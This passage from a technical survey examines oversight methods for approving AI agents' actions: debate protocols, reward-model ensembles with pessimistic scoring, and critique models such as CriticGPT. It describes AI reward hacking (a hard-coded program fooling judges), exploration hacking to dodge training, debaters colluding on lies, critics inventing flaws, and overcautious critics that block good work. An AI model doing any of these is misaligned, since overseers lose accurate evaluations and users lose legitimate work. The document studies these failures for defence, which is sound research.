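A low $\rho$ means that small doubts about the evidence produce only a small doubt about the conclusion. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of those favourable studies (a sixth of all studies), so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 99 claims to be true, $\rho$ is 99.

With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ whatever Bob does. For any strategy of Alice's, honest or not, some Bob can hold her to

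$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}]\le \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

on average over the questions, where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation. This second guarantee doesn't require stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it happens to be right, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so $q$ has to stay small. Their proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training will find one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

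*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the result with a simpler game. Alice states which subclaims are true. If Bob can show that her argument is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of her 66 must then be misreported, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper if he picks one of the 66 at random. If she had claimed only 50 papers, misreporting a single one could have given her a false majority, and Bob would have objected that her argument was too fragile.

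Honesty is the best strategy here on every question and against any opponent, whereas the 2025 result holds only on average and for a Bob adapted to a particular Alice. But the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is $\rho^{-d}$, which is one in 1,024 for $\rho=4$ and $d=5$ levels. An approver who ran only one debate could approve nearly every bad action, so the debate has to run many times. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can avoid this problem if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can query but not inspect.

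A second debater may not always be needed. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations that involve human judgement. They require either that the result stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements are corrupted, or that the judgements have a particular algebraic structure. The first condition is close to stability, and human judgements seem unlikely to meet the second.

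### Debaters who have to learn the judge

The results so far describe good play by debaters who already understand the judge. In training, debaters have to learn from verdicts what the judge accepts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each of $T$ rounds, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question, a Responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the right answer. The aim is for the Proposer to give few wrong answers in total.

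The objective of minimising worst-case losses does not distinguish between strategies for the Responder. In the worst case the Proposer is right every time and has unanswerable arguments, so every Responder loses all $T$ rounds. By this standard, a Responder that always concedes is as good as any other.

Lechner and colleagues use a one-question game to show the damage a Responder can do by always conceding. The Proposer chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments, strong or weak. The judge gives the right answer after the strong argument, whatever the Responder says, but after the weak argument accepts whichever answer the Responder names. The Proposer has a 25% chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If it does, a Responder that always concedes names the same wrong answer and the judge approves it. The Proposer then has no reason to change, so it keeps giving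 the wrong answer forever and the judge approves it every time.

They replace loss with regret, which for the Responder means losses beyond those it could not have avoided. Call a round irrefutable if the Proposer gives the right answer with an argument that no reply can defeat. The Responder's regret is its losses minus the number of irrefutable rounds, and the Proposer's regret is simply its losses. Then

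$$\text{wrong answers}\le \text{Proposer's regret}+\text{Responder's regret}$$

This holds because the Proposer makes no mistake in an irrefutable round, and in any other round one of the debaters suffers a loss that counts as regret. In the game above, a Responder that minimises regret always names the opposite answer, and the expected number of mistakes falls from at least $T/4$ to at most 1.5.

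This warning concerns worst-case loss, and ordinary training may do better. A Responder trained on its average win rate scores higher by objecting where objections succeed, so training gives it some incentive not to give up. Regret is also hard to use directly, because a developer would have to know which rounds were irrefutable.

Minimising regret can also fail. In another constructed example, opposed debaters that minimise worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. This looks risky for approval gaming, because their cooperating debaters already share the goal of finding the truth. Irving and colleagues rejected a reward for joint honesty because the two agents could collude on consistent lies.

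The result about faulty judges is more worrying. Lechner and colleagues construct cases where cooperating debaters make at most $d$ mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, but make a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$ if the judge errs in $k$ rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the error rate can settle at the rate of bad labels, but in debate it may stay several times higher.

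### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's example is an AI agent that does AI research in a sealed datacentre, which the developer resets after each task. The developer uses debate to judge the agent's papers and also its actions. Judging actions this way is close to step-level approval, since the debates address questions such as whether this is the right next action for the research question.

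The developer has to argue that training has nearly reached the equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its policy. The evidence for this is thin. Efficient methods exist for finding equilibria in small games whose strategies fit in a table, but debate between neural networks is not such a game. Irving and colleagues described one way training could go wrong. Both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

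The debaters must also try the strategies that would earn them the most reward. A model might avoid a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to get it.

The judge also has to be good enough. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to cancel out over training, but not systematic ones. In their sketch, a model usually stands in for the human judge, so the developer must show both that people judge well and that the model imitates them faithfully. The model might also collude with the system it judges. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

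Even a perfect equilibrium with a careful judge might give wrong answers, because some truths are hard to defend step by step. An experienced researcher may know that an experiment is a waste of time without being able to prove it. A debater might also use one word in two senses in different branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only one branch would miss it. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this.

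Finally, the agent must not be able to do serious harm with the few errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training during deployment and on a setting where disaster would require many bad actions. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### One action and a judge with habits

Step-level approval makes some of these conditions easier to meet. Irving and colleagues already proposed a separate debate for each action an agent takes in an environment, so the formal game fits step-level approval. Small steps also limit the harm one wrong approval can do. The hard-coded sorting program remains an easy case, because a single failing test settles the debate.

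No such test exists for contacting a supplier before checking the stock. A debate about the supplier would end in judgements about evidence rather than in the outcome itself, just as the raters in the caffeine example judge the quality of a study. This may be acceptable, because MONA requires only the approver's forecast. A debate could bring that forecast closer to what the approver would conclude after long reflection.

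Stability is a bigger obstacle. A forecast that combines many independent signs can be stable, but a plan in which ten things must all go right has a $\rho$ of 10 at that level alone. A protocol that requires stability would reject many such plans, including good ones, and an agent trained on its verdicts would probably become timid. That is acceptable where errors are dangerous, but a developer with a deadline might relax the requirement.

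The proofs' weakest point is their reliance on the judge. These models define the correct answer as whatever the judge's individual judgements add up to. If a judge trusts a clean test report even after an opponent has shown a failing input, the hard-coded program counts as good, and the honest debater has nothing to refute. Debate can supply facts that the judge lacks, but the theorems don't protect against errors the judge still makes after hearing both sides. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work with a judge who is wrong on some questions.

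Such errors may become common in debates even if the judge makes few of them on ordinary questions, because the debaters choose the subclaims and training rewards a proposer for steering towards questions that the judge gets wrong. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are probably biased, though a dishonest debater could presumably misuse this power. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, which doesn't help if most of them make the same error.

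## What averaging scores and penalising disagreement can guarantee

A majority vote among judges records only which side each one takes. If several models instead give an action numerical approval scores, the developer can also see how much the scores differ. Four high scores and one very low one may mean that a single model has detected a hack, so it seems sensible to lower the action's overall approval. Whether this works depends mainly on whether the models make the same mistakes.

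### Four rules and five models

Let $R_i(a)$ be the score that model $i$ gives to action $a$, with $k$ models in total. Their mean and variance are

$$\mu(a)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i(a),\qquad \sigma^2(a)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\big(R_i(a)-\mu(a)\big)^2$$

and the standard deviation $\sigma(a)$ is the square root of the variance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, turned such scores into a single reward in three ways: the mean $\mu$, the minimum $\min_i R_i$, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) subtracted the standard deviation instead, which gives $\mu-\sigma$, or $\mu-c\,\sigma$ for a general multiple $c$. Every rule except the mean produces a pessimistic score, which falls below the mean when the models disagree.

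Suppose five models score an honest sorting program 0.70, 0.72, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69. They score a hard-coded one 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.40 and 0.93, because a confident explanation misleads all but the fourth, which detects the stored answers. A third program has a flaw that all five miss, and they score it 0.90, 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90.

| Rule | Honest program | Hack that one model notices | Hack that no model notices |
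|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Mean minus the variance | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus three times the variance | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Of the first two programs, the mean ranks the hack higher, because the one low score reduces the average by only about 0.1. The minimum and the standard deviation rule rank the honest program higher. The variance rule does so only if its weight $\lambda$ is above about 2.7, because squaring a spread of 0.21 gives 0.044. If the same models scored out of 10, a weight of about 0.27 would be enough, so a weight that suits one ensemble may be useless for another. Coste and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 0.5, which would rank the hack higher on the original scale.

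The third program ranks first under every rule. Raising the penalty for disagreement doesn't help, because the five models' scores for this program are even closer together than their scores for the honest one.

### What disagreement leaves out

Models trained on the same data disagree mostly because random choices in training have more effect when data are limited. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on one dataset with identical settings, and the models still gave widely different scores to the same short answer about who created Superman.

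A penalty for this kind of uncertainty should matter less as data accumulate, and it did in a simulation from *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026). An agent chose among actions using a fixed dataset that covered one of them poorly. With the smallest dataset, it chose that action 49% of the time when it used the mean estimate alone, and 23% when it subtracted 0.75 standard deviations from the mean. With the largest, the rates were 2% and 0.1%, and the penalty hardly affected performance.

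More data of the same kind won't remove an error that the data themselves teach. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each model's error into a part $c$ that all the models share and a part $u_i$ of its own. If these parts are independent of one another and every $u_i$ has the same variance $\mathrm{Var}(u)$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=\frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

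Averaging over more models shrinks the part of the error that comes from the models' own errors, but not the part they share. The disagreement $\sigma^2$ measures only the models' own errors, so it can be tiny even when the shared error is large.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation can recover the shared error from the scores alone. Adding any amount to an action's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Five scores near 0.90 could belong to an excellent program that the models judge correctly or to a poor one that they all overrate. To tell these apart, the developer needs outside evidence, such as an answer key, or an assumption about how the models err.

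Shared errors also limit how much a large panel is worth. If the errors of $k$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent models. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten language-model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. The shared errors persisted across different model families, prompt styles and training seeds. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

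The problem is probably worst for the actions that training is most likely to find. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model on responses that a language model produced during training. The reward model predicted the better response in 76% of pairs when the responses resembled its training data, but in only 58% when they did not. Unfamiliar responses also became more common as the language model's training went on. Dai and colleagues warn that all members of an ensemble may overrate the same unfamiliar responses.

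### The limit of averaging

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out what happens as an ensemble grows. They assume a common form of training that maximizes the expected score minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a score $R$, the best policy under this objective is

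$$\pi_R(a)\propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Now draw $n$ reward models independently from some training process and train on their mean score $R_n$. Let $\bar R$ be the average score over all the models that the process could produce, and let $r^*$ be the true reward. If the rewards are bounded, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{R_n}}[r^*]\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\bar R}}[r^*]\qquad\text{at rate } O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

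If the models are right on average, so that $\bar R=r^*$, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble does as well as one trained on the true reward. Quadrupling the ensemble roughly halves the remaining performance gap. But if the models share a bias, performance converges just as reliably to that of a policy trained on the biased reward.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect. The program with the flaw that all five models miss scores 0.20 more than the honest one. With $\beta=0.05$, training multiplies the flawed program's odds against the honest one by $e^{0.20/0.05}$, or about 55. The factor would be the same with five thousand models that scored the programs this way.

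Requiring the models to be right on average is a strong condition. Retraining the same reward model with new random seeds averages out the variation between seeds, but if the people who supplied the preferences liked confident explanations, every run will tend to learn that preference. The rate also omits a constant that Monteiro Paes and colleagues can bound only by $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$ in the worst case, where $M$ is the largest possible score. For $M=1$ and $\beta=0.05$ this bound is about $5\times10^{18}$, so the theorem explains why averaging helps but gives no useful figure for an ensemble of five.

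### Why be pessimistic?

Coste and colleagues justified their penalties mostly by intuition and experiment. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula. They treat an action's reward $r$ as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each model's score equal weight. They then imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a gloomier distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. (This $\beta$ can be the one from policy training, but it doesn't have to be.) The worst the adversary can do is

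$$\tilde R(a)=\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing anything, and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, so the formula gives the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution, the formula becomes $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with a weight of $1/(2\beta)$.

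When one model dissents sharply, the scores don't follow a bell curve, and the variance rule can penalise them too much. With $\beta=0.05$, the full formula gives the hard-coded program 0.48. The variance rule, with the matching weight of 10, gives it 0.38, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the full formula is very sensitive to a single low score. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

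Uncertainty alone doesn't justify any of these penalties. Hahami and colleagues also try a Bayesian derivation, in which they average over the possible rewards without an adversary, and it produces the same formula with the signs reversed:

$$\tilde R(a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

This is never below the mean, so disagreement now makes an action more attractive. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) finds that choosing the action with the highest expected reward does at least as well as any pessimistic rule if a developer wants the best average performance given a prior and the data. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) finds no rule for choosing from fixed data that is best across individual problems, and it characterises pessimism by a weighted worst-case criterion instead.

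The argument for pessimism in approval training has to rest on other grounds. One is that a harmful action may be worse than a missed opportunity. Another is that training favours whatever the models overrate, so an adversary is a reasonable, if crude, stand-in for the agent. But this adversary can only shift weight among the scores the models gave. When all five models score a flawed program near 0.90, the most hostile adversary can lower the score only to 0.89.

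### Guarantees for the worst case

The minimum comes with a simple guarantee. As Coste and colleagues observe, it prevents overestimation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate. Suppose this holds for every action, and let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest minimum score. Then for any alternative $a$,

$$r^*(\hat a)\;\ge\;\min_i R_i(\hat a)\;\ge\;\min_i R_i(a)$$

In the example with one dissenting model, the honest program's minimum score is 0.68, so the winning program's true value must be at least 0.68. Nobody has to know which model is reliable, and it can be a different model for each action. The other four can overrate a bad action by any amount. The guarantee is weak only if some model badly underrates the good action.

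For this reason, guarantees for pessimistic methods typically require good data about good actions, and not about every possible hack. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) obtains such a result for best-of-n, where a developer draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, prove one for training. They train several policies on separate parts of a preference dataset, and for each response they use the lowest of the policies' probabilities, after some rescaling. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result falls short of any chosen comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

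$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^{2}\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons in the data, $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The coefficient $C^*$ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy $\pi^*$. If there is one prompt and $\pi^*$ always gives a response that makes up a tenth of the data, $C^*$ is 10. Methods without pessimism depend on the largest such coefficient over all policies, so a response that makes up a millionth of the data would raise it to a million.

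This result gives no useful guarantee for real language models, because it applies to small, finite sets of prompts and responses, and language models can produce so many texts that the bound would be meaningless. For one prompt, ten responses and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires 27 policies, though two or three were enough in Barla and colleagues' experiments. Adding more can make results worse, because each policy then learns from less data. Like the debate theorems, this theorem takes the raters' judgement as the standard, so an action that reliably fools them counts as good.

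In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply worst-case reasoning to the risk of a single action, which is close to what a step-level approver has to judge. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is true, though nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the true probability, so an action is safe enough if even the most worried member accepts it. Their theorem replaces the committee with the theories that remain plausible given the data. With high probability, the true theory stays in this set, provided it had some prior weight and the threshold for dropping a theory is low enough.

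The same condition suggests a partial remedy for shared errors. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when somebody records it. No data can distinguish the two until the recording fails, so a cautious enough committee keeps both. An ensemble of approvers could similarly include one that predicts that certain kinds of work will fool people. Five reward models trained on the same ratings don't include such an approver unless a developer adds it.

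### The price of caution

An excellent program that one model failed to understand could also get the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.40 and 0.93. A rule based only on the scores must treat it the same as the hack. Taking the minimum score ranks both below the mediocre honest program.

When an ensemble uses its lowest score, adding models raises the risk of rejecting good work. If each model has an independent 5% chance of badly underrating a good action, an ensemble of five will reject it 23% of the time and an ensemble of twenty 64% of the time. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that using the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative. In a simulation by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten options, and too high a reward ended the episode in an explosion. The most cautious settings prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned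 little.

Penalties on novelty have the same drawback. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, criticise an earlier method for blocking better responses that were only slightly unusual. Their method trains a second network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtracts the prediction error from the score. They prove that this improves on ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear setting. In one of their examples, the penalty moved a wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000. But they attribute the drop to the answer's unusual format, so a correct answer in the same format would presumably have fallen too.

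In *UBP2* (2026), penalising uncertain plans at test time on simulated robot tasks lowered the planner's success score from 77.7 to 30.8 on one task and from 36.4 to 6.4 on another, but only from 89.5 to 85.9 on a third. The system had learned with a bonus for uncertainty, so its uncertainty estimates may have reflected what was worth exploring rather than what was risky. A penalty based on such estimates will discourage useful actions without preventing many bad ones.

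In myopic approval training, a plan earns approval only if the approver recognises its value, and lost approval is hard to make up later. If approval is the minimum of five models' scores, all five must recognise the plan's value.

A developer could instead investigate disagreements, since a closer look can separate the hack from the good idea where a formula can't. But this depends on how well disagreement identifies the cases worth investigating. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work in which choosing training examples for a reward model by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

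## Critique models and the human evaluators who use them

When several reward models disagree about an action, the approver learns that something may be wrong but not what the problem is. A critique model gives a reason, which a person can check before scoring the action. Developers usually start by fine-tuning a language model on human-written critiques, and some then improve it with reinforcement learning.

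### Flaws in summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one language model both to summarize an aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. Because the same model did both, any information it had about mistakes when summarizing should also have been available when it wrote critiques.

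Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, a person wrote an honest one, and the same person wrote a third with a deliberate but subtle flaw. Paid reviewers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques they could accept, edit or ignore.

Reviewers who saw a model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Because they might have accepted bad critiques, the people who wrote the misleading summaries checked the results. These checkers judged 71% of the listed flaws valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra flaws were about as real as the ones people found alone, though many were minor. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it.

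Help also made reviewers stricter, lowering their average rating of the model's summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Stricter ratings aren't necessarily a better reward, because most training algorithms respond to differences between scores, so lowering every score equally doesn't change what the agent learns. To improve the reward, help has to make people better at telling a good output from a bad one.

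Saunders and colleagues tried to measure whether critiques make reviewers more accurate by asking people to compare summaries, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the standard. Human-written critiques made a single reviewer significantly more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. The standard was awkward because a reviewer counts as wrong if a critique alerts them to a flaw that all five people missed. The experiment needed far more labelling than the flaw-finding one, and the researchers dropped it.

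They also found that a model may detect flaws it cannot describe. Choosing between two summaries by the model's own estimate of whether each was flawed worked better than choosing by the severity of the flaws it could point out. Larger models did not close this gap. The estimate may partly rely on cues such as a careless author's writing style, which would make a poor critique. An approver who sees only the critique misses some of what the model can detect.

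### OpenAI's code critic

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and added reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family. Most of its training data came from a process they call tampering:

1. A contractor edits a piece of ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
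2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic against it.

In one example, CriticGPT finds a real bug but greatly overstates another problem. A user asks for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`, so a file in `/safedir2` would also pass. CriticGPT flags this bug, but it also describes opening files only for reading as a problem that could create "unintended vulnerabilities".

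CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each review. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code.

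Contractors also marked whether each critique contained a nitpick or an invented problem. CriticGPT produced far more of these than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate "still quite high". Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to do both. A search step let the researchers choose how many claims a critique should make, but they did not know which balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones would produce the best training data.

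In the human-critic teams, a contractor edited a critique written by CriticGPT. Contractors often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by filtering these out. This is useful, but an approver who has to score every step of an agent's task won't have fifty minutes for each step.

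CriticGPT also found problems in data that OpenAI had already used. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers substantially lowered the ratings of only 6% of the answers that had been called flawless. The comparison probably overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, but it suggests that unassisted raters were rating some bad answers too highly.

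McAleese and colleagues report the least encouraging result in an appendix. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and twenty minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had drawn many samples from ChatGPT to find the solutions but only one critique of each. Training creates a similar imbalance, since the agent tries many outputs.

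### Raters who trust the help too much

A critic that only lists flaws leaves the verdict to the human rater. Many AI assistants also give a verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation "might always defer to the AI assistant". If they did, there would be little point in having a human rater.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured this with people who checked whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search correctly judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual raters correctly judged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Because people could still improve on the fact-checker there, the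 researchers used those 280 sentences to compare ten groups of raters. One group worked without the fact-checker, and the others saw different parts of its output.

Raters who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, despite a warning that it might be wrong. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Only the search results with quoted evidence and no conclusion significantly improved overall accuracy. They raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences the fact-checker got right and did not lower it on those it got wrong.

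In a later round, when many raters had more experience, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate than working alone. Assistance that helps novices may therefore be worth removing as they gain experience. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, could easily miss this.

Showing arguments for both sides might prevent over-trust, but the evidence is mixed. One of the ten groups saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters were neither more misled nor more accurate than people without help, and Jain and colleagues think they may have ignored the long text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics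 problems. Half the answers were wrong. An explanation that argued only for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong ones from about 53% to 58%. With arguments on both sides, people accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

These differences are small. In each condition, 25 participants judged four wrong answers each, so five percentage points is about five judgements. Participants who saw the model's full reasoning were also as accurate overall as those who saw both sides, although they accepted more of both the right and wrong answers.

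Sharing a critic creates another problem when several people approve the same action. In a study from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated one conference paper after reading the same AI critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A single paper is very weak evidence, but it makes sense that a shared critique would bring ratings closer together. If every member of a panel reads the same critique, the critic's mistakes become shared errors, and a penalty for disagreement won't detect them.

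These studies suggest that a critic helps an approver more by showing it something to check, such as an input on which the sorting program fails, than by confidently stating that the program is bad.

### What to reward a critic for

One way to train a critic is to use code with deliberately inserted bugs. The main advantage is that the person ranking the critiques knows what a good one should find. Contractors agreed with each other much more often when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained without tampered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The method also needs no answer key, so it could work for an agent's actions. For example, a contractor could take a sensible set of ten tests, replace nine with copies of the first, and write down what the set no longer covers.

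But the bugs people insert differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own. Before the search step, CriticGPT learned not to mention kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on naturally occurring ones. Hacks that an agent finds during training may resemble the inserted bugs even less. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might reduce the difference.

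A second possible reward is whether the critique leads to a better answer. The proposer answers a question, the critic comments, the proposer revises, and the critic earns reward if the revision is correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three versions of this reward on mathematics problems:

| First answer → revision | Revision correct | Improvement | Correction bonus |
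|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of them reliably taught the critic to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Under the first two, critics became too cautious and encouraged the proposer to keep its answer, even when it was wrong. Their similar results aren't surprising, because for any given first answer the two differ only by a constant that the critic can't influence. The correction bonus gives little reward for leaving a right answer alone, and critics trained with it fixed more wrong answers but also led the proposer to abandon more right ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

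Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. The first rewards it only for a correct verdict on the original answer. The second rewards it for a correct revision, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalises it for moving too far from the first-stage critic.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, with a small Qwen model as both proposer and critic, the two-stage critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best critic trained on revisions alone. The revised answers differed much less, with 48.6% correct against 46.1%. A developer who looked only at the revisions would barely notice how much worse the revision-trained critic was at judging. This matters a great deal for an approver, because the score it gives depends on whether the action is good, and the action might never be revised.

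Rewarding correct verdicts also leaves a loophole. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how a model that grades proofs can earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing the flaw. Similarly, a critic might reject the hard-coded sorting program because it returns an empty list for an empty input. The critic is right to reject the program, but an empty list is the correct output. An approver who checks the complaint will find it false, and may then approve the hack.

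*DeepSeekMath-V2* addresses this with a second model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. *CAPE* (2025) reports that a similar check reduced the rate of invented issues from 19% to 4%. The checker can be wrong too, so *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has its checker compare the critic's claims with errors that experts have marked in each proof. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique only if it comes with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a checker with limited time can verify. Witnesses work better for code and mathematics than for forecasts of what an action will lead to.

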